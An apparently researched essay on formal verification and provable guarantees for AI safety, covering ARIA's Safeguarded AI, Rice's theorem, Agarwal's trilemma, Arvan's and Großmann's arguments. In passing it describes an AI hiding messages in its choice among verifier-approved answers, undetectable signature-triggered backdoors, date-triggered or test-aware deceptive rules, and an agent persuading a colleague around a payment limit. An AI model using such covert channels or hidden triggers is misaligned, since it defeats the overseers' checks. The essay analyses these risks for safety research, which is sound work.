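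The argument that nothing can do the provably impossible is limited because an action that is impossible in the model may be possible in the world. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. For example, repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can change the data stored in the next row. Tegmark and Omohundro propose proving properties of the hardware too, down to the physics.

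They go further than the 2024 proposal, which treats a verifier as one route to a guarantee and suggests that extracting a readable program from a network might be another. The proposal recommends developing several methods at once, including weaker ones that are ready sooner. Tegmark nevertheless argued in his talk that AGI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as it is illegal to sell drugs without them.

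### Dickson's objections and Ammann's replies

Andrew Dickson criticised both proposals in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Nora Ammann, one of the 17 people who wrote the 2024 proposal, later answered him and other critics.

Dickson's basic objection is that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. NASA engineers used a verification tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The check showed that bugs would not make the software fail, but it proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and in one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce a 50 per cent failure rate only to about 40 per cent. Dickson adds that no self-driving car comes with a proof that it won't crash, although such a proof would be worth a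 great deal of money.

Ammann agrees that a guarantee is about a model, but she argues that the model only has to be sound, meaning that everything it implies is true, and doesn't have to be exact. A model that implies only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees could be enough. She also points out that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and that in this one they are written down where people can challenge them. Both replies are reasonable, but it is hard to find limits that are true and still useful. A limit of 5 units makes the tank safer than a limit of 1 but wastes half of it.

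The sharpest disagreement is over biology. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes an AI system that could verify, for any given DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful uses is below a set limit. Dickson argues that predicting precisely what a new virus would do requires simulating the virus and a whole human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

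Ammann replies that checking each protein a virus makes against each protein on the surface of human cells is enough to show that the virus can't infect people, without predicting the illness. If no pair would let the virus in, it can't infect anyone. With invented figures of 10 viral proteins and 5,000 surface proteins, this takes 50,000 small simulations instead of a single impossible one. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which Ammann accepts for the sake of a sound model.

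This is a good answer for viruses, if the simulations of protein pairs are reliable, but it doesn't cover Dickson's other example, a sequence inserted directly into the DNA of human cells. Ammann concedes that the full plan is beyond present abilities. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic researcher, was harsher in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that proposals of this kind require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a much easier goal, a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. That requires comparing sequences with a list, so Dickson's argument about simulating bodies does little to undermine it.

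Dickson also doubts that anyone could collect the data to start such simulations. Scientists at Google needed years to map one-millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes. Ammann answers that only an exact prediction needs complete data. The tank example supports her claim, because its verifier needs one measurement, the water level. But that measurement has to be accurate. If the gauge reads half a unit too low, the level can reach 10.5.

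Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to do much of the work. Dickson accepts that it will help with proofs, but he thinks modelling the world and writing specifications are harder. He expects major help with those only from AI far beyond human ability, which would be too late. Ammann expects earlier help from narrow AI assistants that draft models for people to audit. She points out that the success rate on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, rose from 26 to 63 per cent in a year, but this is evidence about proofs, where Dickson already expects AI to help. Her example of WorldCoder, an AI system that writes world models as code, is more relevant but shows only an early version of the ability.

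Dickson's last objection is that a proof about a machine doesn't show that the machine in front of you is the one in the proof. Your machine might have a faulty part or a secret back door, and someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect it. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that countries that distrust each other could check the same certificates, and they compare this to nuclear treaties. Ammann suggests tamper-resistant hardware and cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system, but admits that people would also have to trust the hardware. This brings her close to Dickson's conclusion that such proofs require continuous physical inspection, and nuclear treaties rely on inspections too.

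Ammann also considers a threat that Dickson doesn't raise. An AI system could choose among several safe answers to send a hidden message. If 1,024 answers would pass the verifier, the choice of one can carry 10 bits of information. She would require a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The system could then only give that answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit. Few practical tasks have exactly one acceptable answer, so she would also accept a looser limit on how much the choice can convey.

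### The Safeguarded AI programme

The main attempt to build such a system is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched in 2024 with Dalrymple as director. ARIA planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific world models and proofs to limit the risks of other AI agents. The agency wanted to give AI the kind of quantitative safety guarantees that people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. One group of teams would build the modelling language and proof checker, a second would train the AI, and a third would test the resulting system in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials.

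The plan changed within two years. In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that the programme would no longer invest in specialised AI systems, because general ones were improving faster than expected. ARIA cancelled the AI training part and moved its £18 million to the tools. It later dropped a planned second round of trials in physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page explains that ARIA had hoped, wrongly, that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Nora Ammann replaced Dalrymple, who became technical adviser.

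In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann adds a political reason: timely international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to let large numbers of AI agents write software, hardware designs and models that come with proofs, while people focus on checking the specifications and assumptions. It is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA's programme is no longer centred on the idea it set out to test, a gatekeeper between a powerful AI system and the physical world, though failed proofs were not the reason for the change. Results from the earlier plan are modest so far. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and chose the most promising uses. The team is now building systems with industrial partners, but ARIA's account of the project doesn't include a measured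 safety guarantee.

Cybersecurity offers better precedents. Researchers had already written seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system), and proved it correct. In a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by hired experts on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The proofs took enormous effort, which grew quickly with the size of the software. ARIA is betting that AI can remove that obstacle.

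In September 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page invited teams to use AI to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, working in eight-week cycles. A separate team will attack each finished system. ARIA had not yet named the winners of an earlier call on the same theme. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent to mathematically prove*, reported that the London start-up Sequent had raised $2.2 million from private investors for Alan, an AI tool that searches for proofs that software obeys its safety rules. Both are investments in verified software. An AI-written program that customers run with its proof would be much stronger evidence that this approach works.

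### Mathematics, code and bounded control

The method already works well in mathematics, where the statement of a theorem is the specification and no world model is needed. A trained system can search for a proof by any method, because a checker of a few hundred lines can confirm the result. Tegmark and Omohundro report that an OpenAI system proved 56.5 per cent of a set of test theorems in 2020 and that a Meta system reached 82.6 per cent two years later. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and a computer checked the proofs. People first translated the problems into formal language by hand, and a mistake in translation could have produced a valid proof of the wrong statement.

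Code is similar when people can state exactly what a program must do. If an AI system writes a program to sort a list of numbers, and the specification only requires the output to be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list passes. The designer also has to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest translating old programs into safer programming languages, because the old program then serves as most of the specification. A new program proved to behave identically would repeat the old one's mistakes, so they also require it to be free of certain security flaws.

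Bounded control means keeping a physical system within limits that people can measure, as with the tank or the drone that must not cross a boundary. Ammann adds the examples of electrical grids, supply chains and research processes, where scientists understand the system well enough to model it. She excludes problems that depend on what particular individuals will do, and does not think the approach is promising for chatbots.

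Dalrymple and colleagues explain that chatbots are difficult to verify because whether advice is harmful depends on facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A verifier could enforce an exact rule, such as blocking any answer that recommends more than 4 grams of paracetamol a day, but a smaller dose can still harm someone with a damaged liver. A capable system optimising against a rule can also find outputs that satisfy it but defeat its purpose. The designers could instead forbid advice that the system believes to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to tell what it believes.

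Even a sound world model doesn't solve the problem of verifying advice. If the model allows every reaction a reader might have, almost any advice could lead to harm, and the verifier rejects nearly everything. If it allows only typical reactions, the guarantee doesn't cover unusual readers. Hatfield-Dodds favours using AI to write verified software, but he argues that companies that built AI only for this purpose couldn't compete with those offering general-purpose AI.

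A verifier can enforce some limits on an AI agent but not others. Suppose an office agent can send emails and make payments. A verifier can guarantee that the agent's payments never exceed 500 euros a day and go only to approved accounts. It has no comparable rule for the emails, so the agent could email a colleague and persuade them to send 5,000 euros.

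## The impossibility theorems: what they prove about trained systems

A designed verifier can't check an office agent's emails because nobody has written an exact rule for them. Some researchers argue that even with a perfect rule, no general method could certify that an AI system follows it. They draw on theorems about computation and on an old philosophical puzzle about evidence. Most of the theorems limit what a checker can do across all possible systems, but a developer needs a guarantee about only one.

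### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice proved that if a question about what programs compute has the answer yes for some programs and no for others, then no program can answer it correctly for every program. The theorem covers only questions about behaviour. A program can check whether another program is longer than 1,000 lines, but no program can always tell whether another one will ever print the word "apple". Alignment is a matter of behaviour, and some programs are aligned while others aren't, so the theorem applies to it.

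The proof builds on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can always predict whether a given program will finish or run forever. If such a predictor existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the predictor on the program's own code. The program would then run forever if the prediction was "finishes" and stop at once if it was "runs forever", so the prediction would be wrong either way.

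Now suppose someone had a checker that could decide alignment for every program. To find out whether some program P finishes, they could build a new program, Q, which works as follows:

1. Q receives a user's question and stores it.
2. Q runs P and ignores whatever P produces.
3. If P finishes, Q answers the question exactly as some program known to be aligned would.

If P finishes, Q is aligned. If P runs forever, Q never answers anyone, and we can count a system that never answers as misaligned. The checker's verdict on Q would therefore reveal whether P finishes. Since no program can do that for every P, the checker can't exist. (If silence counts as aligned, Q can give a harmful answer in step 3 instead, and the same argument works with the verdicts swapped.)

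*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) also gives a more direct version, in which someone builds a model that contains the checker's own code. For example, a courier's pricing program could run the checker on itself, then charge 30 euros per kilometre if it passes and the correct 3 euros if it fails, so the checker's verdict would be wrong either way.

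### Why verified software exists anyway

Rice's theorem applies equally to trained systems and to programs that people write by hand. It rules out a checker that works for every program, but it does not rule out a proof about a particular one. Researchers proved the seL4 microkernel correct, for example, after writing it with the proof in mind.

Whether we can prove that a program finishes can depend on how it is written. Consider a procedure that starts with a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Starting from 27 takes 111 steps. Mathematicians believe that this procedure always finishes, but nobody has proved it. An engineer who needed it in a flight computer would add a counter that stops it after 1,000 steps, which would make the proof that it finishes trivial. Similarly, the compiler for the Rust programming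 language rejects ordinary Rust code that it can't show to be free of certain memory errors, including some programs that would have run correctly.

In one respect, a trained network is easier to analyse than an arbitrary program. The networks in ACAS Xu do the same amount of arithmetic for every input and always finish, so the halting problem doesn't arise.

Real computers also have finite memory, so in principle somebody could check every state a machine can reach. Melo and colleagues reply that this is little help in practice, because a computer with *M* bits of memory has 2<sup>M</sup> possible states, and checking them all would take a much larger computer, which would itself need checking.

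### Building from proved parts

Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should stop trying to align arbitrary models after training. They propose starting from a small set of components with a proven property and combining them only in ways that preserve it, which can produce an unlimited number of systems with that property. They see their argument as support for Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to build AI only from provably safe components.

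The worked example is halting. Each layer of a network does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so a network of a hundred layers does too, and it always halts. If the input also has a fixed length, alignment becomes decidable, because a computer can test every input. But an input of only 100 bits has about 10<sup>30</sup> possible values, and testing a billion per second would take 40 trillion years.

Halting is easy to preserve when components are combined, because a finite number of finite steps always ends, but alignment is harder to preserve. Melo and colleagues describe how someone could misuse a safe model by translating a forbidden request into one that the model accepts, then translating the answer back. The translator and the model might each pass any reasonable check on their own, so the developer would need a rule about combinations to prove that the two are safe together.

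They also propose a filter that doesn't require analysing the model. A judge function takes an input and an output and approves or rejects the output. If it rejects the output, the system returns a stock answer that the judge approves. The system therefore never gives an answer the judge would reject, whatever training did to the weights, just as the verifier on the water tank worked without examining the controller.

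The guarantee is only as good as the judge. Melo and colleagues assume that someone has already specified the judge, and they acknowledge that specifying it is the main difficulty in practice. The model must also finish its answer, since the judge can't assess an incomplete one.

Agents make this harder because they run a model in a loop. Software normally cuts off a chatbot's answer at a fixed length, but an agent calls the model repeatedly, and the loop can run indefinitely unless somebody adds a limit. The judge may also approve every step of a sequence that does harm as a whole. Similarly, ACAS Xu satisfied its rules about single advisories and still steered drones into collisions.

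To make agents stop, Melo and colleagues suggest either a counter or a time penalty in the agent's objective. If the agent can earn at most 100 points and each minute loses it 1 point, it has nothing to gain by running past 100 minutes. The penalty works only if the trained agent pursues the objective it was given, which is in doubt, so a counter in ordinary code is safer because it works whatever the agent pursues. Neither makes the agent safe before it stops, and Melo and colleagues say that guaranteed halting makes alignment checkable but does not ensure it.

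### Agarwal's trilemma

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) argues that a checker can have any two of these properties but not all three: soundness (it passes no misaligned system), completeness (it rejects no aligned system) and tractability (its running time is at most polynomial in the number of weights).

Half of the argument uses known results about computation. "Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" proves that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and Rice's theorem covers systems that can carry out any computation. The other half is statistical. A tractable checker can try only a limited number of inputs, and two systems can agree on all of them and differ on others.

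Agarwal illustrates this with a system that has a single weight between 0 and 1. Given an input between 0 and 1, it outputs 1 if the input is larger than the weight and 0 otherwise. We call the system aligned if it outputs 1 for at least 95 per cent of inputs, which means its weight is at most 0.05.

| Weight | Share of inputs that give 1 | Aligned? | Outputs at 0.1, 0.2, … 0.9 | Output at 0.05 |
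|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 96% | Yes | All 1 | 1 |
| 0.06 | 94% | No | All 1 | 0 |

A tester who tries the nine inputs from 0.1 to 0.9 sees the same outputs from both systems. A sound tester can't pass the misaligned system, so must also reject the aligned one, and therefore isn't complete. Testing more inputs narrows the gaps between the tested inputs but never closes them.

### What a single comparison settles

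But the system in the example has only one weight, and anyone who can read it can compare it with 0.05. This check is sound, complete and almost instant. Agarwal argues that the checker must reach the same verdict on two systems that give the same outputs on every input tried. That follows only if the checker has black-box access, but the paper's definitions give the checker the system itself and measure the checker's running time by the number of weights.

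The example is weak even against a black-box tester, who can tell the two systems apart by trying 0.05, as the last column of the table shows. Agarwal's lower bound on the tester's errors allows the boundary between aligned and misaligned to fall in any gap between the tester's inputs, but a tester normally knows the rule before choosing the inputs. A tester who didn't know it could still halve the range of possible weights with each new input, and after 20 inputs would know the weight to within about a millionth of the original range.

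Agarwal also tested the argument on a real network with two inputs and 32 hidden units, trained to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region. A checker that calculates ranges layer by layer proved the rule on up to 49 per cent of the square. For the whole square, it could show only that the output was at least 0.0002. The statistical proof concerns a different kind of checker, since this one reads the weights and covers infinitely many inputs without trying any of them. It may have failed because its ranges were too loose, or because the network broke the rule somewhere, since the network was right on only 95 per cent of the points in a test grid. An exact verifier could have settled which, because such tools handle ACAS Xu networks with 300 units.

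The trilemma still holds despite these objections, because the computational half of the argument is enough to establish it. Unless NP-complete problems have fast solutions, no fast method can verify every ReLU network exactly. But Agarwal is wrong to claim that the statistical barrier would remain even if those problems had fast solutions. In that case, a checker that reads the weights could verify networks quickly and exactly against rules like those for ACAS Xu.

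Engineers also manage without completeness. Bridge codes reject some girders that would have stood for a century, and the Rust compiler rejects some correct programs. If a sound checker rejects 99 good models out of 100, a developer can choose the one it accepts, or use certified training to produce a model that the checker can handle. It is difficult to find a language model that is both useful and easy enough to certify, and the trilemma does not settle whether one exists.

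Agarwal concedes that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to the language models in use today, because they have fixed context windows and finite precision. For these models the relevant limit is NP-hardness. A fixed context window also makes the number of possible prompts finite, but still too large to test exhaustively. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10<sup>470</sup> prompts of 100 words.

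Agarwal's practical advice holds up better than the proof. Agarwal wants anyone who makes a safety claim to state which of the three properties they have given up and what the claim does and does not cover. For example, OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely than its predecessor to produce disallowed content. Agarwal accepts the figure but notes that OpenAI measured it on an internal set of prompts, so it guarantees nothing about how the model responds to other prompts.

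### Arvan's argument from evidence

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, argues more broadly in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025) that a language model's past behavior cannot show which rule it has learned. The model might have learned to tell people the truth, or to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026 and then lie. Every observation made before that date fits both rules. The date has since passed, but any later date would work as well, and there are infinitely many such rules.

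Arvan concludes that no research, including research on a model's internals, can establish which rule a model has learned until it is too late, because it all covers only a tiny share of the situations the model could meet. He thinks people can make AI behave adequately only in the way they make each other behave, through policing, military force and social practices that reward good conduct and deter bad.

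As a criticism of testing, this is correct, and the courier's two models illustrate it on a small scale. But it resembles a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in the mid-twentieth century. Every emerald examined so far supports the claim that emeralds are green, but it equally supports the claim that emeralds are green if first examined before some future date and blue otherwise. Nobody expects the emeralds examined after that date to be blue, though philosophers still disagree about why we are right to prefer the first claim.

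In a forum discussion of the same argument, *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible*, one commenter said the argument would also rule out reliable computer chips. In 1994 Intel recalled its Pentium processors, at a cost of 475 million dollars, because they made mistakes when dividing. Nobody could test every possible division in a lifetime. Intel turned to formal verification, and according to the commenter it has not had another major recall for a design mistake in the 30 years since.

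The chip's designers could examine its structure as well as its outputs, and people can do the same with a small trained network. The courier's one-weight model can't follow a rule about dates, because its only input is a distance and the weight doesn't change. So the proof that its price never exceeds 114 euros within its range will still hold next year, as long as the computer multiplies correctly. Arvan's argument is stronger for large language models, because people can't yet read their structure well enough to exclude such rules.

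Arvan's argument would also rule out knowing how people will behave. A colleague who has been honest for 20 years has behaved exactly like someone who will be honest until their sixtieth birthday and then start stealing. Arvan's remedy has the same problem. We expect police to deter crime because people have so far feared punishment, but that record is equally consistent with people who will stop fearing it in 2030. Either past behavior is no evidence of future behavior, in which case policing is no more dependable than testing, or it is some evidence, and we have to ask how much.

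It probably counts for less with a language model than with a colleague. We share a biology with other people and have long experience of how they turn out, so we have some idea of which hidden rules are likely. The person who started the forum discussion similarly suggested that we may safely assume simple explanations in nature, but not in systems whose training can have complicated side effects.

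Arvan also infers that misalignment is always far more probable than alignment because misaligned rules vastly outnumber aligned ones, but the number of possible rules doesn't determine their probability. Infinitely many whole numbers are larger than six, yet an ordinary die never lands on one. The probability of misalignment depends on which rules training tends to produce. A rule such as "behave well when the situation looks like a test" deserves more concern than one with an arbitrary date, because developers reward good behaviour in tests. Researchers can also look for such a rule, as Anthropic did when it suppressed a model's signs of recognising a test.

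### Flaws that no efficient test can find

Arvan's rules are hypothetical, but a dishonest developer could build something similar. In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved that a company training a model for a customer can plant a flaw that no efficient test will reveal.

One method uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a part to the model that checks the input for a valid signature, hidden for instance in the last decimal places of its numbers. If the signature is there, the model gives whatever answer the company wants. A tester could trigger this behavior only by forging a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible.

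Someone who read the weights might notice the part that checks signatures. But Goldwasser and her colleagues showed that for certain simple kinds of network, whose training begins by drawing some weights at random, the company could instead choose those weights so that even a customer who reads them all can't efficiently detect the flaw. Like the security proof for SIKE, these results depend on an unproved assumption that certain problems are hard.

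The theorems concern a malicious builder and don't show that ordinary training creates such flaws by accident. But they mean that a regulator can't certify a model from an untrusted supplier by testing it, however thoroughly. The regulator would need some control over the training or a proof supplied with the model.

In later work, Goldwasser and other colleagues showed that a customer can sometimes remove a flaw without finding it, provided the intended function has a simple known form. Suppose the courier firm buys a model that charges 3 euros per kilometre but, because of a planted flaw, charges nothing for a trip of exactly 7.31 kilometres. For each trip, the firm picks a random distance, asks the model to price that distance alone and that distance plus the trip, and subtracts the first price from the second. If the random distance for a 7.31-kilometre trip is 12.71 kilometres, the model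 quotes 38.13 euros for 12.71 kilometres and 60.06 euros for 20.02. The difference is 21.93 euros, so the firm gets the correct price for 7.31 kilometres without asking the model about that distance.

The subtraction works because the firm knows that the price should be proportional to distance. Nobody knows a comparable formula for a chatbot's answers.

### Großmann on general and narrow guarantees

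Gerrit Großmann, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, brings many of these results together in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026). He accepts that developers can meet narrow, well-specified goals under restricted conditions, such as keeping an agent to a list of approved actions. But he denies that anyone can generally guarantee the alignment of a complex system in open-ended use.

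Pascal Bergsträßer and colleagues proved in 2026 that checking even simple properties of one idealised kind of transformer is EXPSPACE-complete, which means it can require memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. This rules out a fast general method outright, whereas NP-completeness would rule one out only if P ≠ NP. In the same year, Sarah Ball, Goldwasser and others constructed language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and identified settings in which filtering the outputs is also infeasible. That limits Melo and colleagues' filter, since a judge can be well defined and still take too long to run.

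Großmann acknowledges that these are worst-case results and that particular systems may be easy to verify. He still relies on them, arguing that a general guarantee has to hold in rare and difficult cases. This is true of rare inputs, since a guarantee that a chatbot never helps make a weapon has to cover the strangest prompts. But a developer doesn't have to certify whichever possible network is hardest to verify, and the theorems leave open how much less capable an easier one would have to be.

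He also answers two defences of partial guarantees. He argues that the proofs in Guaranteed Safe AI depend on an accurate model of the world, which is a strong assumption in an open and changing environment. Supporters of the approach agree that the proofs need such a model, so the disagreement is about how often a good enough one exists.

The other defence is that nearly perfect alignment would be good enough. Großmann replies that rare failures add up. If a chatbot fails seriously in one conversation in 10 million and people have a billion conversations with it every day, it will fail seriously 100 times a day. He adds that failures could spread if AI systems copy themselves, and that competition might favour systems that cut corners. Aviation has the same problem and responds with a much stricter limit, so his point is a reason to demand a very low failure rate.

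His best examples are about specifications. Suppose a developer forbids a model from attacking software, and a user asks it to write a secure chat program. The model recognises a previously unknown weakness in a widely used cryptographic library and writes the program to avoid it. It has followed its rule, but the unusual workaround could show an attacker where to look. In another example, an AI system helps a drug company improve the way a protein binds, and a new pathogen that uses a similar interaction later appears. A proof that the system's advice was harmless would have relied on facts that changed.

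Großmann also argues that alignment doesn't carry over from individual systems to groups. He cites a 2026 experiment by Shen and colleagues in which organisations of several AI agents achieved business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. The models had been trained to follow the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude. As Großmann acknowledges, neither this experiment nor the others he cites establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned, so they can't show that perfect alignment fails to carry over. They do show that safety training for single agents doesn't guarantee the safety of a group of them.

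He therefore wants developers and public institutions to keep monitoring the effects of AI instead of relying only on one-time certification. Aviation regulators already do both. They can ground a certified aircraft and require changes if it turns out to be unsafe, as they did with the 737 MAX.
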